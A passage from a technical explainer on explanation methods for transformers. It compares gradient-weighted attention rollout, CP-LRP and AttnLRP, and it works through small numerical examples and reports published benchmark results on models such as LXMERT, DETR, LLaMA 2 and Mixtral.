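The violation test by Liu and colleagues does not detect this loss because it checks only the token with the largest score. A method that drops all opposing evidence can therefore do well if its top token supports the prediction. The simpler 2021 rule, whose scores are never negative, performed best among the methods for transformers in most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. They also found more violations in deeper networks for almost every method they tested.

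### Models with two inputs, or an encoder and a decoder

The simpler rule also covers models that the first method could not handle. LXMERT, for example, processes the words of a question and the regions of an image separately, but in some layers the two sets attend to each other. The matrix for this co-attention connects two different sets of tokens.

The method therefore keeps four score matrices. $R^{tt}$ records how much each text position owes to each word, and $R^{ti}$ how much it owes to each image region. $R^{ii}$ and $R^{it}$ do the same for the image positions. The first of each pair starts as the identity, because every token initially contains only itself, and the other starts at zero. When the text attends to itself, both of its matrices change:

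$$R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar A R^{tt},\qquad R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+\bar A R^{ti}$$

The second update is needed because words that exchange content also pass on what they took from the image earlier. When the text attends to the image, the updates are

$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+(\bar R^{tt})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{ii},\qquad R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar A R^{it}$$

The factor $\bar R^{ii}$ accounts for image positions that may already hold a mixture of regions, and $(\bar R^{tt})^{\top}$ does the same for the text positions that attend to them. The last update covers words whose content has moved to the image side and now returns to the text. The bars on $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ mark a normalization, which is needed because multiplying by gradients usually makes the scores so small that the identity would outweigh them. The method subtracts the identity, rescales each row of the remainder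 to sum to one, and adds the identity back. LXMERT bases its answer on the first text position, so the first row of $R^{tt}$ contains the scores for the words and the first row of $R^{ti}$ contains the scores for the image regions.

In a model with an encoder and a decoder, information moves only from the encoder to the decoder, so three matrices are enough. The researchers used DETR, which finds objects in pictures. Its decoder has one position for each possible object, and the corresponding row of the decoder-to-encoder matrix gives each image region's relevance to that detection.

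They used 10,000 questions about pictures to test LXMERT and VisualBERT, which handles words and image regions as one sequence. The table gives the deletion areas, where lower is better. Accuracy never falls to zero in these tests, because the model can often guess the answer from the input that remains.

| Tokens removed | Rollout | Raw attention | Relevance × gradient | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
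| LXMERT, image regions | 57.23 | 54.17 | 52.75 | 51.10 |
| LXMERT, words | 39.29 | 32.56 | 21.68 | 21.61 |
| VisualBERT, image regions | 58.41 | 50.85 | 49.39 | 49.90 |
| VisualBERT, words | 40.77 | 36.52 | 33.91 | 31.66 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention in all four rows, the reverse of its result on the Vision Transformer. Weighting by gradients improved on raw attention every time, by amounts ranging from less than one point to eleven. The simpler rule beat the first method in three of the four rows, by 2.25 points at most.

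The difference was largest with DETR. When the researchers turned the scores into object masks, the simpler rule reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the first method, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. They excluded small objects and accepted masks that overlapped the true shape by at least 20 per cent, instead of the usual 50. The first method has no rule for attention between encoder and decoder, so they gave it only the last such map. The gap therefore reflects the new update rules more than the choice between relevance and attention weights.

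### Later tests and variants

In *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) compared methods on text using BERT. They masked the words each method ranked highest in five classification datasets and measured the average fall in the model's confidence. On short film reviews, the fall was 0.337 for rollout, 0.374 for raw attention and 0.423 for the simpler 2021 rule. The simpler rule also did better than both on three of the other four datasets, and it tied with raw attention on the fourth, which contains pairs of duplicate questions.

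Song and colleagues' own method restricts relevance propagation to heads that follow grammatical relations or a fixed position, much like those Voita and colleagues identified. This raised the result on the film reviews to 0.438, but choosing the same number of heads at random gave 0.432. Random heads also beat the simpler rule on three of the other datasets. Song and colleagues conclude that irrelevant heads distort the scores. Their results support using fewer heads more clearly than using these particular ones.

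Another criticism concerns multiplication across layers. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found in *SkipPLUS* that multiplying many small numbers can reduce nearly all the scores of some rollout-based methods to almost zero. The simpler 2021 rule avoided this problem on the models they tested, but it performed worse than several older methods on one of them, EVA Large. They got better results with other attribution methods by adding up maps that start from different layers, and often by leaving out the first half of the network, where the maps were noisy. This fits the 2021 ablation, in which the layer near the input was the least informative.

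The difference between multiplying and adding may be smaller than it looks for the simpler rule. For two layers, the product is

$$(I+\bar A^{(2)})(I+\bar A^{(1)})=I+\bar A^{(1)}+\bar A^{(2)}+\bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}$$

Only the last term follows content through an intermediate position. If each row of $\bar A^{(1)}$ and $\bar A^{(2)}$ sums to 0.1, each single-layer term contributes 0.1 and the last term only 0.01. The rule then does little more than add up the layers separately, and it attributes a deep weight mostly to the word that began at that position. Context mixing makes this attribution unreliable. Gradients usually make the entries small, so the small last term may also help to explain why combining layers added so little in the ablation. Grad-SAM, which Mehri and colleagues describe as the same rule with a sum in place of the product, drops the last term.

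Other variants use the gradient differently. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) describes GMAR as using gradients to give each head a single weight before an ordinary rollout. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient of the attention weight as the score, without the weight itself, and combines the scores over the layers. Methods of this kind are still used for medical images, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, discusses several of them.

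All of these variants rely on gradients to measure influence. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) argue in *LibraGrad* that gradients in transformers often measure it poorly, mainly because of normalization. Doubling a vector before normalization leaves the result practically unchanged, so the gradient in the direction of the vector is close to zero, even though everything the later layers receive comes from that vector. In their tests, the simpler 2021 rule beat raw attention on most of the image models but did much worse than raw attention on EVA2-S. To correct the gradients, they treat the divisor in each normalization and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass.

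## Dividing the output score while holding attention fixed

Holding the attention weights and the normalization divisor constant, as *LibraGrad* does, also extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to whole transformers. The simpler 2021 rule gave "good" a score of zero because it discards opposing evidence. LRP keeps negative contributions, and in the two-layer example it recovers each word's exact contribution.

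### The basic rules

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method uses the output score as the output's relevance and passes it back to the pixels. If a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "no cat", the sign of a pixel's relevance shows whether that pixel is evidence for a cat (positive) or against one (negative).

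In a linear layer, input $i$ adds $x_iw_{ij}$ to the sum $z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j$. The epsilon rule gives it the corresponding fraction of the relevance $R_j$:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A residual connection is a sum in which every weight is one, so the same rule applies to it.

Functions that act on one number at a time, such as the cut-off at zero in a feed-forward block, follow the identity rule $R_i=R_j$, because a single input receives all the relevance. The rule doesn't depend on the function's slope, so it avoids the saturation problem. In the earlier example, $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ at $x=3$, it passes the full output of 1 back to $x$.

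Both rules aim at conservation all the way from the output to the input:

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_j R^{(l+1)}_j=\sum_i R^{(l)}_i=\dots=\sum_i R^{(0)}_i$$

In practice, bias terms and the stabilizer $\epsilon$ absorb some of the relevance, so not all of it reaches the inputs. For example, if a layer computes 3 + 1 and the 1 is a constant bias term, the inputs receive only three quarters of the relevance. Bach and colleagues suggest dividing the bias's share among the inputs if necessary.

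### The signed calculation

In the two-layer example, the inputs are −1 for "not" and 3 for "good", and their positions hold −1 and −0.2 after layer 1. A negative output means a negative review. With the attention weights held constant, each layer is an ordinary linear layer, and the readout is

$$0.1\times(-1)+0.9\times(-0.2)=-0.10-0.18=-0.28$$

The backward pass starts with a relevance of −0.28. The position of "not" supplied −0.10 of it and the position of "good" supplied −0.18, so these are the relevances at the middle layer. The −0.10 goes entirely to the word "not", because that position drew only on itself. The −0.18 belongs to a mixture, in which "not" contributed −0.8 and "good" contributed +0.6 to a sum of −0.2:

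$$\text{not}:\;-0.18\times\frac{-0.8}{-0.2}=-0.18\times4=-0.72$$

$$\text{good}:\;-0.18\times\frac{0.6}{-0.2}=-0.18\times(-3)=+0.54$$

"Not" therefore has a relevance of −0.82 and "good" has +0.54, which add up to −0.28. (The signs are the reverse of those in the previous section, which explained the negative of the output.) "Good" counts as evidence for a positive review, even though the vector at its position lowered the output. Splitting the −0.18 in proportion to the attention weights, 0.8 and 0.2, would have given "good" about −0.04, which has the wrong sign.

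The multipliers 4 and −3 add up to one, but each is larger than one in size, and they grow as the two contributions get closer to cancelling. If the input for "good" were 3.9, its position would hold only −0.02, and the multipliers would be 40 and −39. Bach and colleagues warn that relevance can become arbitrarily large when a sum is close to zero.

The large multipliers would do no harm here, because the relevance at that position would shrink at the same rate, and −0.018 × 40 is still −0.72. They can do harm when a large relevance reaches a sum close to zero. Suppose the inputs 1 and −0.99 add up to 0.01, and the sum then goes through a function that returns about 0.5 for any input near zero. If the identity rule passes a relevance of 0.5 back to the sum, the two inputs receive 50 and −49.5. Bach and colleagues justify their rule for functions that return zero at zero, such as the hyperbolic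 tangent, where this is less of a problem.

A larger $\epsilon$ limits the multipliers but weakens conservation. Setting it to 0.2 at the position of "good" would reduce them to 2 and −1.5, and half of the −0.18 would disappear.

### A correct total is not a correct division

Conservation guarantees that the scores add up to the output, but it does not determine the individual scores. In the two-word example, a score of −0.14 for each word would also add up to −0.28. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which each input's share depends only on the absolute size of its contribution. Under this rule, "not" would receive −0.17 and "good" −0.11, so both words would now appear to support the negative rating. The rule gives every input the same sign as the output, which is rarely realistic.

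Bach and colleagues also propose a rule, used in practice, that divides the positive and negative contributions separately to avoid sums near zero. But if each side receives half of the −0.18, both words get −0.09 from that position, and "good" again ends up with the wrong sign. Arras and colleagues note that rules of this family suit convolutional image networks, while the epsilon rule has worked well for text.

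LRP is a set of constraints that many procedures satisfy, and conservation alone does not determine which one to use. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adds the condition that a faithful division should approximate the function the layer computes as closely as possible. This is easy for a linear layer. It is harder in a transformer because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

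Early applications of relevance propagation to transformers handled products poorly. Voita and colleagues gave each factor a share of the relevance equal to that factor divided by the sum of the factors. If an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of −1, the weight receives −4 times the relevance and the value receives 5 times. The shares add up to one, but the sum of a weight and a value has no meaning. Chefer, Gur and Wolf restored the totals by rescaling after each step, but did not change the rule for products.

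### Why Gradient×Input fails in a transformer

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, started from Gradient×Input, which can be written as a form of LRP. If $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the inputs and outputs of some component, the chain rule gives

$$R(x_i)=x_i\sum_j\frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear layer, Gradient×Input is the epsilon rule with $\epsilon=0$. For any other component, we can check whether Gradient×Input conserves relevance by comparing the total at its input with the total at its output.

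Doubling all the inputs gives a rough check of whether Gradient×Input conserves total relevance. It does if the outputs double too. If they quadruple, as the product of two inputs does, the total doubles. If they stay the same, the total falls to zero. Attention and normalization both fail this check.

Doubling the vectors that enter an attention head doubles the content it mixes, but it also changes the scores that determine the weights. Let $y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$ be the head's output at position $i$, leaving out the value matrix, which is a separate linear step. Let $s_{ij}$ be the scores before the softmax, and $x'_i$ the vector that supplies the query. Ali and colleagues proved that

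$$\sum_j R(x_j)+\sum_i R(x'_i)=\sum_i R(y_i)+2\sum_i\mathrm{Cov}_i(s_i,x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

The covariance measures how far the scores and the vectors vary together, with each token counted according to its attention weight. It appears twice because a score depends on both a key and a query. Each of these routes through the weights adds one copy to the relevance that travels through the content. The extra term is unlikely to be zero, since the model computes the scores from the same vectors. (The proof assumes that scores and vectors average to zero, but the general expression in the paper's appendix reduces to the same formula without that assumption.)

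For example, suppose a head reads two tokens with the values −1 and 1, its scores are proportional to these values, and its weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The output is 0.6, and the covariance between scores and values is 0.44. The relevance assigned by Gradient×Input therefore sums to 0.6 + 2 × 0.44, or about 1.49, instead of 0.6. The excess differs from head to head, so the final explanation overstates the contribution of some heads and understates that of others.

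Normalization has the opposite effect. The version in BERT, called LayerNorm, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ under the root (a different constant from the one in the epsilon rule):

$$y_i=\frac{x_i-\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

Subtracting the mean conserves relevance. The division destroys nearly all of it:

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\sum_i R(y_i)$$

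With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, about one millionth of the total remains. The individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative values can cancel. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). For the output 0.6, Gradient×Input assigns +0.384 to the 3 and −0.384 to the 4. These scores describe how small changes would affect the output, but they sum to zero and so do not explain where the 0.6 came from.

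In a model that normalizes before each block, some relevance bypasses the normalization through the residual connection. BERT normalizes after the residual addition, so all the relevance has to pass through the normalization.

### Two rules and a small change to the code

Ali and colleagues replaced both steps with linear ones for the purpose of the explanation. In an attention head, they hold the weights at the values the model computed for the given input. The head then has the form of a linear layer, and the basic rule for linear layers gives

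$$R(x_j)=\sum_i\frac{a_{ij}\,x_j}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,x_k}\,R(y_i)$$

The signed calculation above used this rule in both layers. The vectors that supply the queries and keys receive no relevance in those roles.

In normalization, they hold the factor $\alpha=1/\sqrt{\varepsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$ constant. Only the subtraction of the mean remains. It is linear, with a weight of $\alpha(1-\tfrac1N)$ between a number and its own normalized value and $-\alpha\tfrac1N$ between any two different numbers, where $N$ is how many numbers the mean covers. The factor $\alpha$ cancels in the rule for linear layers:

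$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij}-\tfrac1N)}{\sum_k x_k\,(\delta_{kj}-\tfrac1N)}\,R(y_j)$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the vector (3, 4) is normalized without subtracting the mean. Its first number becomes 3/5 = 0.6, and holding the length fixed at 5 assigns all of that 0.6 to the original first number and none to the second. This conserves the total but leaves out the second number's effect on the length, since a larger second number would have made the first one smaller after normalization.

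Nobody has to program these fractions. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, the command `detach()` marks a quantity as a constant for the backward pass. Detaching the attention weights and the normalization factor leaves the model's output unchanged, and ordinary Gradient×Input on the modified model then produces the LRP scores. The reason is short. With constant weights, the gradient at an input is

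$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}=\sum_i a_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

Multiplying both sides by $x_j$ and writing $R(y_i)/y_i$ for $\partial f/\partial y_i$ gives the attention rule.

Arras and colleagues point out that this route involves no division and so needs no stabilizer. If the input for "good" were exactly 4, the two contributions at its position would cancel. The explicit rule, with any $\epsilon$ above zero, would then send nothing back from that position, and "good" would score zero. The detached version would still give "good" a score of +0.72 and "not" a score of −0.82.

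A complete implementation also has to apply the identity rule to the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. Arras and colleagues note that the 2022 code left this out and used ordinary gradients there. The two methods agree for ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, but BERT uses a smoother function called GELU. At an input of 1, the ordinary gradient gives about 29 per cent more relevance than the identity rule. The code can correct this by writing the activation function $g(z)$ as $z\cdot[g(z)/z]$ and detaching the part in brackets.

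Later papers call the method CP-LRP, after the "conservative propagation" in the original title. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as treating the product $O=AV$ as linear in $V$ while holding $A$ fixed. In a linear model, CP-LRP scores equal leave-one-out scores.

### The 2022 experiments

Ali and colleagues first checked whether the scores sum to the model's output, using film-review sentences and handwritten digits, which a graph version of the transformer processed as connected patches. The LRP sums followed the output closely, with small deviations that the researchers attribute mainly to bias terms. The Gradient×Input sums did not, and on the digits they were almost anticorrelated with the output.

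This check treated the sum of a token's embedding and its position vector as the input. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proved that conservation fails if the total omits the position vectors' share of the relevance. If an embedding contributes 3 to a number and the position vector contributes 1, a quarter of the relevance belongs to the position. A score for "good" as the fifth word may therefore partly reflect the word's position.

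The main experiments covered seven text datasets, the digits, and a set of molecules classified by whether they inhibit a certain enzyme. The text models were right on 81.3 per cent of film-review sentences and 88.1 per cent of full reviews. The graph models for digits and molecules had only two layers.

In the first test, the researchers replaced every token with an unknown-word marker and then restored the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring. They measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. In the second test, they removed tokens in order of absolute score, starting with the smallest, and measured how much the model's logits changed, so lower is better. For molecules, they added and removed graph nodes instead of tokens.

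| Method | Restoring: full reviews | Restoring: review sentences | Restoring: emotions in tweets | Restoring: molecules | Removing: review sentences | Removing: molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.624 | 3.97 | 1.95 |
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.554 | 0.653 | 2.43 | 1.77 |
| Attention × gradient (simpler 2021 rule) | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 2.26 | 1.66 |
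| Gradient×Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 2.10 | 2.06 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 | 2.02 | 2.08 |
| LRP, normalization constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 1.78 | 1.65 |
| LRP, both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 1.56 | 1.61 |

Holding normalization and the attention weights constant gave the best result in both tests on all nine datasets. Most of the gain over Gradient×Input came from the normalization rule. On review sentences, this rule alone raised the first score by 0.060, and adding the attention rule raised it by another 0.001. Across the nine datasets, adding the attention rule to the normalization rule raised this score by 0.001 to 0.015. By itself, the attention rule made two of the results slightly worse than Gradient×Input. It helped more in the removal test, where it supplied 0.22 of the 0.54 improvement on review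 sentences. The experiments are therefore strong evidence for holding normalization constant and much weaker evidence for holding the attention weights constant.

The restoring test also favours methods with signed scores, since they restore opposing words last, which the simpler 2021 rule can't do.

The results for the digits show that a method can produce a good ranking without conserving relevance. Gradient×Input scored 0.942 in the restoring test, nearly as high as LRP's 0.948, although the sums of its scores were almost anticorrelated with the output. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found something similar in newer image models that reduce their resolution in stages. When they applied existing LRP rules to five such models and used ordinary gradients wherever a rule was missing, the relevance fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large.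 The maps still located the objects well, because a map that adds up to zero still has a highest point. Tests of ranking or location therefore can't detect this error, but it matters when reading a score as a share of the output. Nishankar and colleagues added the missing rules and held attention weights constant by default.

The method is also fast, because detaching parts of the model shortens the backward pass. On the film-review sentences, an explanation took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for Gradient×Input and 0.024 for the prediction itself.

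All of these figures come from small models from 2022. In 2025, Arras and colleagues tested newer models on choosing between singular and plural verbs, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On Llama 3.2 1B, it was in 69 per cent of sentences with LRP, 37 per cent with Gradient×Input and 24 per cent with random scores. Plain Gradient×Input therefore remains a poor choice for transformers.

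Ali and colleagues also used their method to look for bias in DistilBERT. They explained the difference between the positive and negative scores for film reviews and collected the relevance of every name, which had to be signed to show whether the name pushed the rating up or down. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names that pushed reviews most strongly towards a positive rating were mostly common Western male ones, such as "lee" and "barry", while "chan", "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among those that pushed hardest towards a negative one.

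### The cost of constant weights

Treating the attention weights as constant makes the output score simple to divide, but, as in ALTI-Logit, words get no credit for influencing where each position attended.

Suppose a model reads "Anna lives in Rome. Ben lives in Oslo. Ben lives in" and has to name the city. In a simplified one-layer version, the value vectors contribute +1 for "Oslo" and −1 for "Rome", and a positive output means Oslo. The second "Ben" supplies the query, which gives "Oslo" a weight of 0.9 and "Rome" a weight of 0.1. The output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the relevances are +0.9 for "Oslo", −0.1 for "Rome" and 0 for "Ben". But replacing the second "Ben" with "Anna" would swap the weights and change the output to −0.8, so "Ben" has zero relevance even though it determined which city the model chose.

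In a deep model, "Ben" would probably receive some relevance, because part of its content also passes through value vectors and residual connections. The relevance scores would still omit its influence on the attention weights at every layer. They would also omit the influence of word order on those weights in models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama. These models represent position by rotating the queries and keys, so a word's position affects the output only through the attention weights (and, in text generators, through the mask).

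One argument for accepting this loss comes from earlier work on recurrent networks, which Ali and colleagues cite. In those networks, a gate controls how much of a signal passes. Giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate had a theoretical justification and worked better than gradient methods. On this view, an attention weight is a gate, and the explanation shows what information reached the output, given where the model attended, but not what would change if a word were removed. Achtibat and colleagues object that stopping the relevance at the softmax avoids the problem of nonlinear attention instead of solving it.

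## Sending relevance through the attention weights themselves

CP-LRP gave the second "Ben" no relevance because that word supplied nothing that the model copied, although it determined where the model attended.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a large language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". With the attention weights held constant, the researchers could explain that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word rather than another.

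The researchers therefore split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. A feature is a pattern in the hidden vector that a separately trained network has picked out. One feature at the position of "Sally" represented the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers removed it only from the calculation of the attention scores, in roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, and did not change the content that those heads copied. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally". Other heads had earlier marked "Sally" as the word after "Aunt", so the first "Aunt" probably mattered because it made "Sally" easier to find.

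Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to give such words their share of the relevance without training an extra network. It keeps the basic LRP rules for linear layers, treats normalization as CP-LRP does, and adds rules for products and for the softmax.

### Splitting a product equally

Gradient×Input doubles the total relevance at a product $ab$, such as an attention weight times a value, because it assigns $ab$ to each factor. The linear approximation of $ab$ consists of these two terms and a constant of $-ab$. Achtibat and colleagues divide this constant equally between the factors, which leaves each with half of the product's relevance. The Shapley value gives the same split if a missing factor counts as zero, because the product is then zero whichever factor is missing.

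For a whole head, $O_{ip}=\sum_j A_{ij}V_{jp}$, where $p$ runs over the numbers in a value vector. The epsilon rule first divides the relevance of $O_{ip}$ among the terms of the sum, and each term then splits its part between its two factors:

$$R(A_{ij})=\sum_p\frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}+\epsilon}\,R(O_{ip}),\qquad R(V_{jp})=\sum_i\frac{A_{ij}V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip}+\epsilon}\,R(O_{ip})$$

The stabilizer $\epsilon$ takes the sign of $O_{ip}$. The 2 in the denominator is what keeps the total the same.

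In the two-layer "not good" example, the readout is −0.28, of which the position of "not" contributes −0.10 and the position of "good" contributes −0.18. Half of each contribution goes to that position's attention weight and half to its value, so the weight and value each receive −0.05 for "not" and −0.09 for "good".

A value vector thus gets exactly half of what CP-LRP would give it. Content that passes through two attention layers keeps a quarter of its CP-LRP relevance on that route, and content that passes through three keeps an eighth. Residual connections involve no such product, so they don't reduce relevance in this way. Compared with CP-LRP, AttnLRP therefore gives more weight to content that took few attention steps to reach the output. (The result can also depend on the order in which a program multiplies three or more factors.)

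### The softmax rule

The relevance of the weights now has to pass back through the softmax. Let $x_i$ be the attention scores in one row and $s_i$ the resulting weights. A weight rises with its own score and falls when any other score rises:

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x_i}=\begin{cases}s_j(1-s_j)&\text{if } i=j\\-s_i s_j&\text{if } i\neq j\end{cases}$$

Achtibat and colleagues approximate the softmax by a linear function at the actual scores:

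$$s_j\approx s_j\Bigl(x_j-\sum_i s_i x_i\Bigr)+\text{constant}$$

Each score receives relevance in proportion to its term in this approximation. From its own weight, a score gets $x_i(1-s_i)R(s_i)$, and from every other weight it gets $-s_ix_iR(s_j)$. Together these make

$$R(x_i)=x_i\Bigl(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Bigr)$$

In the example, the readout's weights are 0.1 and 0.9, which the softmax produces from scores of 0 and $\ln 9\approx2.197$. The incoming relevances are −0.05 and −0.09, with a sum of −0.14:

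$$\text{not}:\;0\times\bigl(-0.05+0.1\times0.14\bigr)=0$$

$$\text{good}:\;2.197\times\bigl(-0.09+0.9\times0.14\bigr)=2.197\times0.036\approx0.079$$

The result for "good" is positive because a higher score for that position takes attention away from the position of "not", which holds the more negative value, and so raises the output.

But the rule does not conserve relevance, since it receives −0.14 and passes on 0.079. The constant in the approximation absorbs the remaining −0.219. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax over $N$ scores returns $1/N$ for each even when every score is zero, just as a layer with a bias term has an output when its input is zero. Arras and colleagues accept the same justification.

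Forcing conservation at this step causes a worse problem. If the softmax passed its relevance back unchanged, the score for "not", which is zero, would receive a relevance of −0.05. The next step divides relevance by the score, so it would divide by zero. Achtibat and colleagues saw this instability on LLaMA 2-7B with two such rules, one that passed relevance through unchanged and one that spread the constant evenly over the scores. Relevance values reached about $10^{15}$ in size, and the maps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP or CP-LRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

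### The same attention, different relevance

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 1 to both scores in the example leaves the weights at 0.1 and 0.9, but the rule now gives

$$\text{not}:\;1\times(-0.036)=-0.036,\qquad\text{good}:\;3.197\times0.036\approx0.115$$

The total is still 0.079 because the terms in brackets always add up to zero. But the total is now divided differently between the words, even though the model's attention and output have not changed.

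How much this matters depends on where the extra 1 comes from. It may come from a bias in the key vectors, which adds the same amount to every score in a row, as *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) shows in a derivation of the transformer's gradients. The bias then receives its own share of the relevance at the next step, and the words get the same relevance as before. If the extra 1 comes from content that the two keys share, the change remains, and part of a word's relevance reflects something that had no influence on where the head attended.

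### From scores to queries and keys

An attention score is itself a sum of products, $x_{ij}=\sum_r q_{ir}k_{jr}/\sqrt{d_k}$. The equal split therefore applies again, in the form that You and colleagues write out:

$$R(q_{ir})=\sum_j\frac{q_{ir}k_{jr}/\sqrt{d_k}}{2\,x_{ij}+\epsilon}\,R(x_{ij}),\qquad R(k_{jr})=\sum_i\frac{q_{ir}k_{jr}/\sqrt{d_k}}{2\,x_{ij}+\epsilon}\,R(x_{ij})$$

With the original scores, the 0.079 splits into 0.040 for the query at the readout and 0.040 for the key at the position of "good". The relevance then passes back through the linear maps that produced these vectors. Each hidden vector can thus collect relevance as a value, as a key and as a query. According to Bakish and colleagues, methods of this kind still don't assign relevance to position.

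The rules do give "Ben" some credit. With the same weights and values as before, and scores of $\ln 9$ for "Oslo" and 0 for "Rome", the relevances are:

| Word | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "Rome" | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Second "Ben" | 0 | 0.10 |
| Absorbed by the softmax's constant | – | 0.20 |

AttnLRP gives "Oslo" a relevance of 0.55, of which 0.45 comes through its value and 0.10 through its key. In a deep model, the key at "Oslo" would also contain information about the first "Ben", so that word would get part of the 0.10.

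The second "Ben" receives little relevance, though, given that replacing it with "Anna" would change the output by 1.6. Its relevance also shrinks as the head concentrates its attention more on one token. If "Oslo" had a weight of 0.999 instead of 0.9, the relevance of "Ben" would fall from 0.10 to about 0.003, because small changes in the score would then hardly affect the weight. Achtibat and colleagues discuss this saturation and note that the equal split still sends relevance to the value vectors, so some of the explanation remains. But a query that almost fully determines where the head attends gets almost no relevance. AttnLRP is therefore better at showing that a word directed attention than at measuring how much that affected the output.

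Kamath and colleagues' method splits an attention score into feature pairs that add up to it exactly, but it does not show how the scores at different positions compete in the softmax. It also requires feature networks trained for the model under study.

### The 2024 experiments on text

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models from 2022 and 2023. They used it to explain LLaMA 2-7B's next-word predictions on Wikipedia articles and its classifications of film reviews, with 4,000 samples of each. To score the explanations, they replaced token embeddings with zeros, once starting with the most relevant tokens and once starting with the least relevant, and recorded the model's logit at each step. The score is the area between the two curves. A good ranking produces a large area, a random ranking produces an area near zero, and a ranking in the wrong order produces a negative area.

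For Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL, the evaluation used questions about a short text that the models had answered correctly. It measured how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the passage that human annotators had marked as the answer, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

| Method | LLaMA 2: next word | LLaMA 2: film reviews | Mixtral: questions | Flan-T5: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
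| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Rollout | −3.49 | −0.64 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| CP-LRP | 7.85 | 1.72 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout (simpler 2021 rule) | 9.79 | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP had the best result in every column, though gradient-weighted rollout tied with it on Flan-T5. Plain rollout did worse than random scores in three of the four columns. Its area was negative for next-word prediction, which means that removing the tokens it ranked lowest hurt the prediction more than removing those it ranked highest.

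A second measure for the question tasks compared all the positively scored tokens with the marked answer. On Flan-T5, the overlap was 0.84 for AttnLRP and 0.53 for gradient-weighted rollout, which spread positive scores over much of the background. On Mixtral, AttnLRP came second with 0.72, behind AtMan with 0.83. AtMan weakens the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect.

It would be easy to credit the lead over CP-LRP to the attention weights. However, newer models contain other products too. LLaMA's feed-forward blocks multiply two vectors that both depend on the input. Mixtral also has a routing layer, in which a softmax decides how much each of several alternative feed-forward blocks contributes. Ali and colleagues had not discussed these layers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by holding one factor constant. They then replaced its rules with their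 own, one type of layer at a time:

| AttnLRP rules in use | LLaMA 2: next word | LLaMA 2: film reviews | Mixtral: questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CP-LRP) | 7.85 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 9.49 | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| Attention and feed-forward products | 10.93 | 2.50 | 0.78 |
| Attention, feed-forward products and routing | – | – | 0.96 |

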